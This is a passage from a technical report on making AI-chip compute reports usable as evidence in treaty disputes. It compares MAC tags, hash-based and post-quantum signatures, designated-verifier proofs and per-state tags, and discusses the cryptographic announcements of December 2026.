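M may be able to support its accusation with power readings, network records, satellite images or the results of an inspection. Suppose T's own reading of the data centre's power use is high. If high readings occur 80% of the time when H cheats and 20% when it doesn't, T's confidence rises from 30% to 63%. If M then produces a tagged report and f is 0.9, T's confidence stays at 63%.

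T could also make an error that favours M. Suppose M can see the power readings too and, when H is innocent, forges a report in nine out of ten weeks with high readings and in no other weeks. M would then forge in only 18% of all weeks in which H is innocent, so T might think that M rarely lies. If T used this figure and treated the report as independent of the power reading, it would in effect count the power reading twice and reach 90% instead of 63%.

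Ansari notes that real power readings cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often they would raise a false alarm. Classifiers that combine power with network and chip data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who is trying to hide the training. In the running example, H admits that the chip was busy and disputes only how busy. A power reading for the whole building may not settle that, but a meter on the rack could help.

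Who collects the evidence also matters. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each use their own satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's efforts, a provision borrowed from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. These sources would help M reach its own conclusion. But if T has no satellites and sees only M's summary, it relies on M for the corroboration as well as the report. T would do better with commercial images it buys itself or inspectors it chooses.

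*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes evidence that depends much less on M. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and gives enough detail about a workload for a second data centre, trusted by both sides, to rerun part of it. If the results match, the chips did run the declared workload. H could use this to account for its 1.2 × 10^20 operations, but it would also have to show that the chip had no time left for another 1.2 × 10^20. The larger obstacle is that the trusted data centre needs access to H's code. In some futures where states need such checks, the code could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

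Other evidence can settle a dispute even when the cryptographic record is missing. A chip card authenticates a cash withdrawal with a key it shares with the bank. In 2009 an English county court heard the case of Alain Job, who denied making eight withdrawals charged to his account. The bank had deleted the detailed authentication data after 180 days. The judge still found for the bank, partly because there was no record of successful attacks on such transactions and partly because the withdrawals came from machines near Job's home that he regularly used. Murdoch and Anderson, who include this case among their examples, argue that in practice the card system does not produce reliable, verifiable and repeatable evidence. A treaty dispute would have far fewer past cases to reason from, and H and M would both have more to gain from a sophisticated attack than a card thief does.

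### Challenging the chip again before witnesses

T might instead ask to test the chip. Witnesses from T choose a new nonce, send it to the chip and collect a report and its tag. They then give M the report without the tag and ask M to compute the tag. If M returns the same 32 bytes, M almost certainly shares a key with the chip, since a random guess would match with probability 2^-256. M does not have to reveal k.

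This test answers one possible objection from H, that M never had the right key and so could not have checked any reports. But it also proves that M can forge the chip's reports. It does not show whether report 57 is genuine, because the chip will respond to the new nonce in the same way regardless of who made report 57's tag.

M could also give T the key. T could then confirm that the tag on report 57 is valid, but a forged tag would also be valid. The chip would then need a new key, because T could forge its reports with the old one.

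Tschofenig and colleagues say that a device must not give evidence to an untrusted challenger, because an attacker could relay the messages and pass the device's answer off as its own. Even the limited result would therefore require the witnesses to be authorised challengers and to know that the answer came from the chip in front of them, not from another chip.

A live test can also examine what a chip is doing at that moment. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test that uses timed cryptographic puzzles and memory behaviour to tell whether a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip, is running a large workload. The test does not depend on the manufacturer's measurements or a secure area inside the chip. It could help an inspector who arrives unannounced, but it cannot recover the count for week 57.

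This would require the chip to keep a record of its past activity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists a tamper-evident log of chip activity as an example of a mechanism that would help with verification. If the chip kept such a log, the witnesses could request the entry for week 57 and receive it in a new report bound to a nonce they had chosen. T would need k to check this report, good reason to think that H did not have k, and a connection to the chip that M could not interfere with. With all three, T could learn what the chip had recorded without relying on the old report.

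Murdoch and Anderson similarly recommend that bank cards keep an audit log, with separate keys from those used for payments. They point out that repeating the original checks adds little, because a disputed transaction has usually passed them already, so they want a mechanism that is checked only when there is a dispute. On an AI chip, separate keys would help only if M did not hold them too.

### Who authorised the chip to run

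Shared keys cause the same problem for messages sent to the chip. The shared keys in Petrie's fallback blocks are enough to make a chip act on a licence, but they don't prove to an outsider that the authorizer issued it.

Suppose M is the authorizer and H's chips have carried out a forbidden training run. H presents the licences and says that M approved the run. M replies that H extracted the keys from the blocks and made the licences itself. T can check that the licences are valid, but they would be valid in either case. If several treaty states hold copies of the keys, any one of them could also have licensed the run in secret, and the others could not prove which one did.

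Simmons observes that armies can tolerate this problem because commanders trust subordinates not to forge their orders, and subordinates trust commanders not to disown real ones. Rival states cannot count on such trust.

Petrie's main design avoids the problem by using signatures. Each block checks them with public keys stored in read-only memory, as Ansari describes. H could keep its signed licences as receipts and show them to T, provided that only the authorizer has the private key.

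The question also arises for software. Baker and colleagues suggest that if states do not trust the chipmaker, they may be able to give a verifier of their choice the chipmaker's authority to approve software. If M held that authority and approved software with tags, H could blame M for a program that miscounted operations, and M could not prove that it had never approved the program.

### How to spot the problem in a proposal

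Designers can easily miss the lack of non-repudiation because a tagged report works for the party that holds the key. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides international AI agreements into rules, an institution that resolves disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking. It then examines whether the mechanisms are technically feasible. That is a sensible scope for a study, but a mechanism can be feasible in this sense and still give the institution nothing it can use in a dispute.

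*Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) describes an example from outside AI. An electricity meter condenses its sensitive data into a single hash and authenticates it with HMAC, and the network operator's management system checks the result with its own copy of the key. A match is meant to confirm that the data came from a genuine device. It confirms this to the operator, but not to a regulator who suspects the operator of changing the data.

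These questions should expose the problem in most proposals:

- Who can compute a valid tag? The list should include the manufacturer and anyone who keeps a backup of the key. If a likely accuser is on it, T cannot rely on the tag.
- Does "signed" mean a digital signature? Hu's document describes HMAC as a "symmetric cryptography signature scheme". In Arm's report format, the label COSE_Sign1 indicates a signature and COSE_Mac0 a MAC tag. One common profile requires receivers to accept both, so a log entry that says "valid" does not reveal which one the chip used.
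- If the chip does use signatures, where did its private key come from, and did anyone keep a copy?
- Could H have obtained the key, and how would T find out?
- Does any of the supporting evidence reach T without passing through M?
- In a dispute, can T check anything that M has not already checked?
- If H's chips need permission to run, can H prove who gave it?

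## Checking whether digital signatures are still available

A report authenticated with a MAC convinces nobody who distrusts M, so a designer should accept MACs only if the chips cannot sign. That seems more likely in December 2026 than it did a month earlier, because AI companies have found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. These weaknesses are a good reason to change signature algorithms, but not to give up signatures, because some signature schemes need only a hash function, as HMAC does.

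### The announcements of December 2026

On December 2 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It gave a new reason, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agency did not say which systems, as Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The NSA and two other US agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

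Anthropic (2026) gave more detail on December 5 in a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics, while testing unreleased models. Neither company has named an algorithm or published its methods. According to the statement, NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are not affected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

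The most specific public advice comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes him telling organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. His advice is a precaution, and neither the companies nor the NSA have confirmed the risk.

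The announcements already weaken signed reports as evidence, even if nobody exploits the weaknesses. Suppose M is the United States, whose government heard about the weaknesses before the public did. M shows T a report signed with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve algorithm, and H replies that M now knows how to forge such signatures. H may be wrong, but T can't check. Old reports have the same problem, since anyone who learns to forge signatures can also backdate a forged report.

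### Anthropic's lattice results

The obvious replacement for ECDSA is ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Its security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. The joint statement says this work is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses.

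Anthropic believes the algorithm has no practical effect on ML-DSA. Ryan (2026) points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Anthropic's paper calls the attacks impractical for the standard's parameters. However, Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run, though it still counts ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

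Outside cryptographers broadly agree. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed panel of 21 of them, estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA with the new algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the ring degree, n, becomes very large, because its running time grows only as n^O(log n) for lattices of a fixed rank. ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising the rank instead.

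CIRG expects the attack to improve, however, and cannot say whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. Treaty designers have more reason than most to follow this advice, because a report may have to serve as evidence in court ten years after the chip signed it.

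Newer signature schemes deserve more caution. Earlier in 2026, one Anthropic researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview took a week to develop an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that nobody had deployed.

### A signature made from a hash function

In 1979, Leslie Lamport described a signature scheme that a chip could use to sign a single report without relying on number theory or lattices.

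1. The chip picks 512 random secrets of 32 bytes each and arranges them in 256 pairs. In each pair, one secret stands for the bit 0 and the other for the bit 1.
2. It hashes every secret with SHA-256 and publishes the 512 hashes. These are its public key, and they take up 16,384 bytes.
3. To sign the report m, the chip computes the digest SHA-256(m), which has 256 bits. For each bit it releases one secret from the matching pair: the first if the bit is 0, the second if it is 1. The signature is therefore 256 × 32 = 8,192 bytes long.
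4. T computes the digest of m, hashes each released secret and compares the result with the published hash.

Suppose the chip has signed a count of 1.2 × 10^20 operations and M wants to change it to 2.4 × 10^20. This would change about 128 of the 256 bits in the report's digest. For each changed bit, M needs the other secret in that bit's pair but has only its hash. Finding one secret from its hash would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 2^128 steps on an ideal quantum computer. M can check the signature without being able to make one, which a MAC does not allow.

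HMAC can remain secure even if someone finds collisions in its hash function, which are pairs of messages with the same digest. But a plain Lamport signature on one of those messages would also be valid for the other. The standardised descendants of Lamport's scheme reduce this risk by hashing a fresh random value together with the message.

The December findings give no reason to doubt the hash functions themselves. SLH-DSA, one of the NIST standards that the joint statement calls unaffected, is built entirely from hash functions in the SHA-2 or SHA-3 family. If SHA-256 failed badly enough to break these signatures, a designer would have little reason to trust HMAC-SHA-256 either.

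### One public key for five years of reports

A Lamport key can safely sign only one report. Ralph Merkle's solution was to gather many one-time keys under a single short public key.

Suppose the chip needs to sign one report a day for five years, which is at most 1,827 reports. It prepares 2,048 Lamport keys, the next power of two, and hashes each 16,384-byte public key down to 32 bytes. These hashes are the leaves of a tree. The chip hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, which produces 1,024 values. Repeating this produces 512 values, then 256, and so on. After eleven rounds, one 32-byte value remains, the root, which is the only public key anyone has to record.

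To sign report 57, the chip uses leaf 57. The signature now contains the following:

- the leaf number
- the 256 released secrets (8,192 bytes)
- the hashes of the 256 secrets that stay hidden (8,192 bytes)
- eleven more hashes, one from each level of the tree (352 bytes).

T hashes the released secrets and combines the results with the hashes of the hidden secrets to rebuild the one-time public key. T then hashes that key to get the leaf, combines the leaf with the eleven other hashes in turn, and checks that the result equals the root. The signature takes up 16,736 bytes plus the leaf number.

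The chip can derive all million secrets from one 32-byte seed instead of storing them. A modest circuit that computes a million hashes a second could build the whole tree in a few seconds. At the weekly rate of the running example, the tree would last 39 years, so there would be plenty of leaves for repeats and tests.

LMS and XMSS, the two schemes in NIST's 2020 standard for this kind of signature, use the same tree with more compact one-time keys. They hash each secret repeatedly to form a chain, and the position along the chain encodes several bits of the digest at once. With one common setting of LMS, 34 chains do the work of Lamport's 512 secrets. (This has a different purpose from the hash chains used for delayed key release.)

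### Sizes and costs

The sizes below follow from the published standards, and the hash counts are estimates based on the standards' parameters. Neither LMS nor XMSS has a standard single tree with exactly 2,048 leaves, so the table uses the next larger standard size for each.

| Scheme | Size of tag or signature | Work to make one | What the chip must remember between reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 32 bytes | 2 hashes | Only the key |
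| ECDSA with curve P-384 | 96 bytes | Elliptic-curve arithmetic | Only the key |
| LMS, 32,768 leaves | 1,612 bytes | About 4,200 hashes, plus upkeep of the tree | The key and the next unused leaf |
| XMSS, 65,536 leaves | 2,692 bytes | About 1,500 hashes, plus upkeep of the tree | The key and the next unused leaf |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 7,856 bytes | About 2 million hashes | Only the key |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | Lattice arithmetic, repeated about four times on average | Only the key |

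The larger size of signatures hardly matters for AI chips in a data centre. If 42,000 chips each sent one report a week, M would receive 1.3 megabytes of tags, 68 megabytes of LMS signatures or 330 megabytes of SLH-DSA signatures each week. Signing is also fast enough for weekly reports, since the circuit above would finish an SLH-DSA signature in about two seconds. LMS requires building a tree once, which takes about 280 million hashes, or nearly five minutes on the same circuit.

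SLH-DSA doesn't need to keep count of used leaves. It chooses a place in a very large structure of trees based on the message, and signs with a key that can safely sign a few messages, so an occasional repeat does no harm. This design makes it slower and its signatures larger, but that is probably acceptable for chip reports, because the record of used leaves is the weakest part of LMS and XMSS.

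The US list of algorithms for national security systems leads to a different choice. Stern's slides on the list (March 2026) give ML-DSA-87 for general signatures and LMS or XMSS only for signing software and firmware. SLH-DSA is not on the list. LMS and XMSS suit software signing because a company signs a few releases a year in a guarded facility, whereas a chip in H's data centre would sign in a building run by the party with the most to gain from a fault. However, the list is for American purchasing, and a treaty need not follow it.

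A cautious designer could have each chip sign its report with both ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA, and have T accept the report only if both signatures are valid. A forger would then have to break both schemes. The two signatures would take up 12,483 bytes.

### What happens if a chip reuses a one-time key

Suppose a chip signs two different reports with the same Lamport key. Their digests differ in about 128 places, and the chip has now released both secrets for each of those places, so M can use either bit there. To forge a report, M only has to find one whose digest matches the signed digests in the other places, where they agree. M can search for it by trying different nonces, since M chooses the nonce.

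| Reports signed with the same key | Bits of the digest that M still has to match, on average | Attempts needed to forge a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 2^256 |
| 2 | 128 | 2^128 |
| 3 | 64 | 2^64 |
| 4 | 32 | 2^32 |

Ten thousand graphics processors, each computing ten billion hashes a second, would need about two days for 2^64 attempts. One processor would finish 2^32 attempts in under a second. M may do better than the table if it can predict the chip's reports and choose its nonces to suit them. LMS and XMSS are more fragile than plain Lamport signatures, and signing two reports with the same key can be enough to make forgery practical.

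The chip therefore needs a counter that never goes backwards. If the chip signs first and updates the counter afterwards, a power cut in between will make it use the same leaf again. It should update the counter first, even though this will sometimes waste a leaf. If the counter is in ordinary flash memory, H can copy the memory, let the chip sign, and restore the old copy. A safer design would burn one antifuse for each leaf before using that leaf. This takes only 2,048 antifuses, though H might still try to make the chip skip the burn by disturbing its power supply.

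H has a motive to make its own chip reuse a leaf, because it could then disown every incriminating report on the ground that anyone could have forged it. But reuse leaves evidence in the form of two different reports with valid signatures and the same leaf number. The treaty could specify in advance that H is responsible for any such pair, since H has custody of the chip. H will accept this only if it is confident that M cannot cause reuse remotely.

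Somebody could also use up the leaves by asking for thousands of reports. The chip should answer only M's requests and limit how many it answers each day. A MAC is enough to authenticate these requests, as it is for Petrie's licences.

### What chip makers use now

Today's main products sign their attestation reports using elliptic curves. Nvidia's H100 uses ECDSA with the P-384 curve, as do AMD's server processors that isolate a customer's workload. Intel's equivalent processors use ECDSA with the smaller P-256 curve. If Prince's advice is sound, all of these signature schemes need replacing.

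Replacement signature schemes are on their way. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source design for the security block inside a data-centre chip. Its first version could check LMS signatures on firmware, and version 2.0 added circuits for ML-DSA, so that a chip can have an ML-DSA identity alongside its elliptic-curve one. SPDM, the protocol through which the H100 delivers its reports, gained support for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in version 1.4. But backing an open design doesn't commit a company to using it in a particular product, and a chip that can check LMS signatures on firmware cannot necessarily produce them on reports. A treaty designer should therefore ask which schemes each model of chip can sign with.

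American purchasing rules also encourage the move to quantum-resistant signatures. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. An executive order from June gives the most valuable federal systems until the end of 2031 to adopt quantum-safe signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Chip makers will want to sell to these customers, so they may add signatures that treaty designers can also use. By December 2026, Ryan had seen post-quantum signatures in fewer protocols than post-quantum encryption, which was more urgent because a quantum computer built later could decrypt data encrypted now. Some systems had begun to use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates.

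### Chips already in data centres

Chips that H has already installed are harder to change. The NSA warns that hardware roots of trust, the fixed components on which a device's security is built, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that owners may have to replace the hardware. Whether a firmware update can add a new signature algorithm depends on which parts of the signing process are built into the chip's circuits and which run as code.

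An old chip can still produce digital signatures if it has a security processor that runs updatable code, receives the measurements directly and keeps secrets from H's software. The chip's old circuit may compute only ECDSA, but the security processor can compute SHA-256 in code and produce an SLH-DSA signature without that circuit. It can derive the seed from a secret already inside the chip, provided nobody outside has a copy. SLH-DSA is the natural choice because it needs no counter, and an old chip may not have one that H cannot roll back.

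Firmware cannot help if fixed circuits do all the cryptography, as in Petrie's symmetric blocks. It is also not enough if the only updatable code runs where H can read its memory, since H could then copy the new key. A third obstacle is that the chip checks the maker's signature before accepting an update, normally with an algorithm fixed in read-only memory. Anyone who can forge that signature can install firmware that signs false counts, even if the new signing algorithm is sound.

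If the parties update the chips while the old algorithm is still secure and then permanently disable further updates, a later break of that algorithm does little harm, but nobody can fix bugs in the new firmware. If the old algorithm has already been broken, inspectors would have to load the firmware themselves and guard the chips from then on. If neither approach is possible, H must replace the chips or attach another device that can sign. The designer has to settle for MACs only if the parties rule out both replacing the chips and attaching a device.

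### Enrolling a key before witnesses

T normally relies on the maker's certificate to know which chip a public key belongs to, but the maker may have signed that certificate with the algorithm in doubt. H might also suspect an American chip maker of keeping copies of the private keys for the US government. The parties can deal with both problems by watching the chip create its key.

1. Delegations from H, M and several third parties meet at the factory or the data centre. They agree on the firmware beforehand, and each confirms that its hash matches the version it has examined.
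2. Each delegation gives the chip a secret random number through its own equipment. The chip hashes these together with a random number of its own to make the seed. M could then compute the seed only if it learned every other party's number and the chip's own.
3. The chip builds its key and outputs the public part, which is 32 bytes for SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s and 56 bytes for LMS.
4. Each delegation sends a fresh nonce, and the chip signs it. This shows that the chip in the room holds the private key.
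5. All delegations record the serial number beside the public key and keep a copy of the list.

For 42,000 chips, the list takes only a few megabytes. The delegations can put it in a separate Merkle tree and reduce it to one 32-byte root, or 64 hexadecimal characters. They can print the root on paper and sign it in ink, so the record does not depend on any digital signature. A state that joins the treaty years later can ask H and M separately for the list. If the two rivals supply the same root, the new member has little reason to doubt it.

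The ceremony cannot reveal a hidden circuit that leaks the seed, so the parties would still want to take apart a random sample of chips. The ceremony would also be slow. At five minutes a chip, enrolling 42,000 chips one at a time would take 3,500 hours. Enrolling ten at a time around the clock would take about two weeks, and a factory could go faster by enrolling whole racks together.

A cheaper method works remotely. Each chip generates a hash-based key and signs the public part with its existing ECDSA key, and all parties record the result at once. The new key is as trustworthy as the ECDSA key was on that day. In 2025 most engineers would have accepted this without much thought. After the December announcements, a host could object that M might already have been able to forge the ECDSA signature, and T would find it hard to dismiss the objection.

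## Giving each named verifier its own proof

A signed report can convince anyone who checks it, which may be more than H wants. Cryptographers have designed proofs that convince only parties named in advance, called designated verifiers. If the chip names only M, T is no better off than with a MAC, but if it also names T, T can check the report without trusting M.

### A proof for one verifier

Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo built these proofs on an either-or statement in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (1996). For a chip report, the statement is that either the chip authenticated the report or whoever made the proof holds M's private key. M can rule out the second possibility but T cannot, as with a MAC tag.

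The construction uses powers of a number g modulo a large prime p. These powers repeat after q steps, where q is also prime. The chip has a private key x and publishes y = g^x. M has a private key x_M and publishes y_M = g^(x_M). Computing a private key from its public key requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers if p is large enough. A number u, which is also a power of g, represents the report in the calculation.

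1. The chip computes s = u^x. This value ties the report to the chip's private key, but outsiders cannot check it unaided.
2. The chip picks random numbers w, r and t and computes c = g^w · y_M^r. The value c commits the chip to w.
3. It computes a = g^t and b = u^t.
4. It hashes c, a and b together to get a number h.
5. It computes d = t + x(h + w) modulo q, and sends M the report with s, w, r, a, b and d.

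M recomputes c and h and accepts if a · y^(h+w) = g^d and b · s^(h+w) = u^d. If s is wrong, both equations can hold for at most one value of h + w. A cheating prover could hit that value only by luck, because c fixes w before the hash determines h.

M can escape this restriction because it knows x_M, which lets it open c to any w. To forge a proof, M picks d, k and e at random, where e will equal h + w. It computes a = g^d · y^(−e), b = u^d · s^(−e) and c = g^k, and hashes them to get h. Then it sets w = e − h and r = (k − w)/x_M modulo q. Both equations hold, whatever report M started from and whatever value it used for s. An outsider could detect the forgery only by recognizing that s is wrong, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without one of the private keys involved.

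Jakobsson and colleagues deliberately let M forge proofs so that M could not use one to convince anyone else, a property known as non-transferability. Even if M gives T its private key, T learns nothing about who made the proof. A designer who replaces a MAC with a single-verifier scheme to convince T therefore still has the same problem. The replacement does simplify key management, since the chip needs only M's public key and the two never have to exchange a secret.

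Some later schemes are effectively MACs. *A Compact Post-quantum Strong Designated Verifier Signature Scheme from Isogenies* (Renan, 2025) proposes one in which the signer and the verifier each combine their own private key with the other's public key and a random value sent with the signature. Both get the same secret values, which they hash together with the message.

The value s gives the 1996 construction one advantage over a MAC. M can forge a proof about s, but it cannot compute the right s for a report that the chip never authenticated. In a dispute, T could take M's copy of report 57 to the chip and ask for a new proof about the same s that names T. If M invented the report, the chip could prove to T that s is wrong. Jakobsson and colleagues mention contracts as a use for such delayed confirmation. Delayed confirmation requires that the chip still works and that H lets it respond,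 so a treaty would have to specify what T may infer if H reports that the chip has burned out.

### Several verifiers with a joint key

The same paper extends the method to a group of verifiers. The chip multiplies the public keys of M and T and uses the product in place of y_M when it computes c. Forging a proof requires the sum of the two private keys, which neither state knows. Each state is therefore convinced by the proof as long as its own private key is safe. Adding more states doesn't make the proof longer, because the chip only multiplies in their public keys.

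Each state has to prove that it knows its private key when it registers its public key. Otherwise M could choose a number z, wait for T to publish its public key y_T, and then announce g^z / y_T as its own. The product of the two public keys would be g^z, so M could use z to forge proofs that T would accept.

Jakobsson and colleagues describe a related trick against H. The chip names only M, but M and T have secretly generated M's key together, and each holds half of it. M could not have forged a proof alone, so T would be convinced by a report that H thought only M could rely on. To prevent this, they suggest that a verifier prove that it knows the whole key while it can communicate only with the registration authority.

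With a joint key, the group can deny a leaked report only if outsiders find it plausible that every member helped to forge it. Damgård, Haagh and colleagues, in *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*, give the example of an official who sends a signed tip about corruption to three reporters. If one reporter was undercover and unreachable at the time, the other two could not have forged the signature without her, so it must be genuine. The problem would be worse for a treaty council, because nobody would believe that 51 governments, some of them H's allies, had joined M in forging a report against H.

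### Making sure the verifiers agree

Damgård and colleagues therefore require that any subset of the verifiers be able to produce a convincing fake, but not to fool the other verifiers. M could then show outsiders a forged report, but T would reject it. They also require consistency, which means that no sender, even with help from corrupt verifiers, can make a signature that one honest verifier accepts and another rejects.

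Consistency matters a great deal in a treaty. Suppose H tampers with a chip so that its reports pass M's check but fail everyone else's. M would accuse H in good faith, and every other state would conclude that M had forged the evidence.

Their basic construction starts with a separate single-verifier signature for each state. The chip then proves that these signatures are either all real or all simulated, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond that fact. A proof that all the signatures are real would be too strong, because a subset of states could not fake it without the other states' keys. If T finds that its own signature is real, it can rule out that they are all simulated, so it knows that the other honest states will accept theirs.

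Such signatures must grow with the number of verifiers. Any subset of states can produce a fake that its members' keys accept and all other keys reject, so someone with every state's key could work out the subset from the fake alone. There are 2^193 possible subsets of 193 states, so the signature needs at least 193 bits, or 25 bytes. Actual constructions are much larger.

### Naming a judge in advance

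If the states in a treaty all accept a court or technical secretariat, they may not all need to check reports. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme that fits this arrangement, though it was designed for reporting abuse in private messaging. Alice sends Bob a message, Bob may report it to a moderator, and the moderator must be able to tell whether Alice sent it. In a treaty, the chip takes Alice's place, M takes Bob's, and T takes the moderator's.

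The chip makes a signature that names the judge as its verifier. It attaches a proof that the judge will accept the signature, and this proof names M as its verifier. The judge checks whether certain values in the signature have a particular algebraic relationship (they form a Diffie-Hellman triple), and the chip proves to M that they do. The judge therefore isn't needed until a dispute arises.

Two guarantees make the scheme's reports useful as evidence. Receiver binding means that M cannot frame H with a report the chip never made. Sender binding means that the chip cannot send a report that M accepts and the judge rejects, so when M accepts a report, it knows the judge will accept it later. Outsiders still cannot tell a genuine signature from a fake, even if the judge's key leaks.

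The proofs need little storage or computing time. Tyagi and colleagues' signatures take up less than 500 bytes each, so signatures for 42,000 weekly reports would total about 21 megabytes, and their software needed under 10 milliseconds. Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian have since cut the moderator's computation sixfold and its communication sevenfold (*Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging*, 2026).

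However, the judge cannot prove to others that the report is genuine. Other states would have to take the judge's word for it, and a court set up after the report was made could not check it without the original judge's key.

### Post-quantum versions

All these schemes use public-key cryptography, and many use the kind that quantum computers threaten. The 1996 proofs depend on discrete logarithms, asymmetric message franking depends on the Diffie-Hellman problem on an elliptic curve, and Damgård and colleagues' most efficient version depends on both Diffie-Hellman and RSA-type assumptions. Shor's algorithm would break all three, so a chip maker that has given up ECDSA because of the December announcements has no reason to adopt them.

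Post-quantum replacements exist but are new. Renan's survey of single-verifier schemes includes two based on error-correcting codes that failed to provide non-transferability. It also includes one based on isogenies (maps between elliptic curves) that other researchers broke. Renan's own isogeny scheme has short signatures, around 550 bytes with the prime he specifies. Researchers still disagree about how well the best quantum attack on its underlying problem would work in practice.

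*LaSDVS* (2025) uses lattices instead, and its signatures are much shorter than those of earlier lattice schemes. It relies on ring versions of the lattice problems, which are usually more secure with a larger ring degree. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm works best when the ring degree is large, so a designer should have this scheme's parameters checked against it.

Hashimoto, Yamashita and Hara (2025), in *Foundations of Multi-Designated Verifier Signature*, support several verifiers by combining ring signatures, which hide the signer among a group, with public-key encryption. They evaluated their schemes with post-quantum components and consider them practical. They obtain consistency by adding a zero-knowledge argument, which a chip would also have to implement and rival states would have to inspect.

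### One tag for each state

A chip that can compute only MACs can still give each of several named verifiers its own proof. It holds a separate secret key for each state and attaches one tag per state to every report m. The tag for state j is t_j = HMAC-SHA-256(k_j, m), and only the chip and state j know k_j.

M cannot forge T's tag. Suppose M wants to double the count in report 57. M can compute its own tag for the altered report but does not have k_T, so it is in the same position as the adversary in the MAC security game. M may have seen thousands of T's tags on earlier reports, and may even have chosen the nonces in them, but the game allows the adversary to do both. So if T's tag verifies, T can conclude that the chip made the report.

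The conclusion depends on k_T being secret. If M has a powerful intelligence service and T is a small state with a modest computer security budget, the chance that M has stolen k_T may be much higher than the one in a thousand assumed earlier for signatures.

The costs below are for 32-byte tags and keys and the 42,000 chips of the running example.

| States with a key | Tags on each report | Tags sent per week | Secret keys in total |
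|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (M and T) | 64 bytes | 2.7 megabytes | 84,000 |
| 51 (a council like the test ban's) | 1,632 bytes | 69 megabytes | 2,142,000 |
| 193 (all UN members) | 6,176 bytes | 259 megabytes | 8,106,000 |

Computing 193 tags takes about 386 hashes, which is trivial. But the tags total 6,176 bytes, not much less than the 7,856 bytes of the smallest standard SLH-DSA signature, which anyone can verify. Cutting each tag to 16 bytes would halve the total and still leave a forger only one chance in 2^128 per guess.

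The keys are the bigger burden. Signatures require a public list of 42,000 keys, while tags for 193 states require delivering 8.1 million secret keys, each to only one state. If the chip maker loads these keys at the factory, it can forge reports to every state. Each chip could derive its 193 keys from a single internal seed to save memory, but each state would still have to collect its keys in secret, and anyone who extracted the seed could forge any of that chip's tags.

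Per-state tags are therefore reasonable for two or three states, or perhaps a small council with fixed members, but they make little sense for every state in the world if the chips can sign.

### Good tags for some states and bad tags for others

Per-state tags lack consistency because M can check only its own tag and cannot tell whether the other 192 are valid. Damgård and colleagues reject such tags for group messaging for this reason.

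H can exploit this without a key. The reports leave through H's network, where H can replace every tag except M's with random bytes. M still accepts the report and files it. If M later accuses H, T finds that its own tag is invalid but cannot tell whether H corrupted it or M invented the report and used random bytes for the other tags. T therefore cannot settle the dispute, just as it could not with a single MAC.

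The chip can prevent this by computing M's tag over the report and all the other tags. M would then notice any change in transit and could ask for the report again the same day. This does not help if the chip itself produces bad tags because it is faulty or H has tampered with it. M could send T a random sample of reports to check each week. If 1% of T's tags were bad, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. H would have to agree to let T see the sample.

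Computer scientists have met the same difficulty in a system with lower stakes and easier tests. *Authenticated Byzantine Fault Tolerance Without Public-Key Cryptography* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a service that runs on 3f + 1 computers, called replicas, and keeps working correctly even if an attacker controls f of them. One replica, the primary, proposes the order in which to process clients' requests, and the others confirm it. Signatures had made such systems slow. A 200 MHz processor took 43 milliseconds to make an RSA signature but about 10 microseconds to compute a MAC. Castro and Liskov therefore replaced most signatures with a list of MAC tags, one for each replica that had to check the message.

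They acknowledged that a replica could no longer prove to the others that a message was authentic, and that a dishonest client could send tags that were good for some replicas and bad for others. They had to defend against three attacks:

- Honest replicas might process different requests and end up in different states. A replica therefore endorses only requests that it can authenticate. It will process one that it cannot authenticate if enough others have endorsed it, because at least one of those must be honest.
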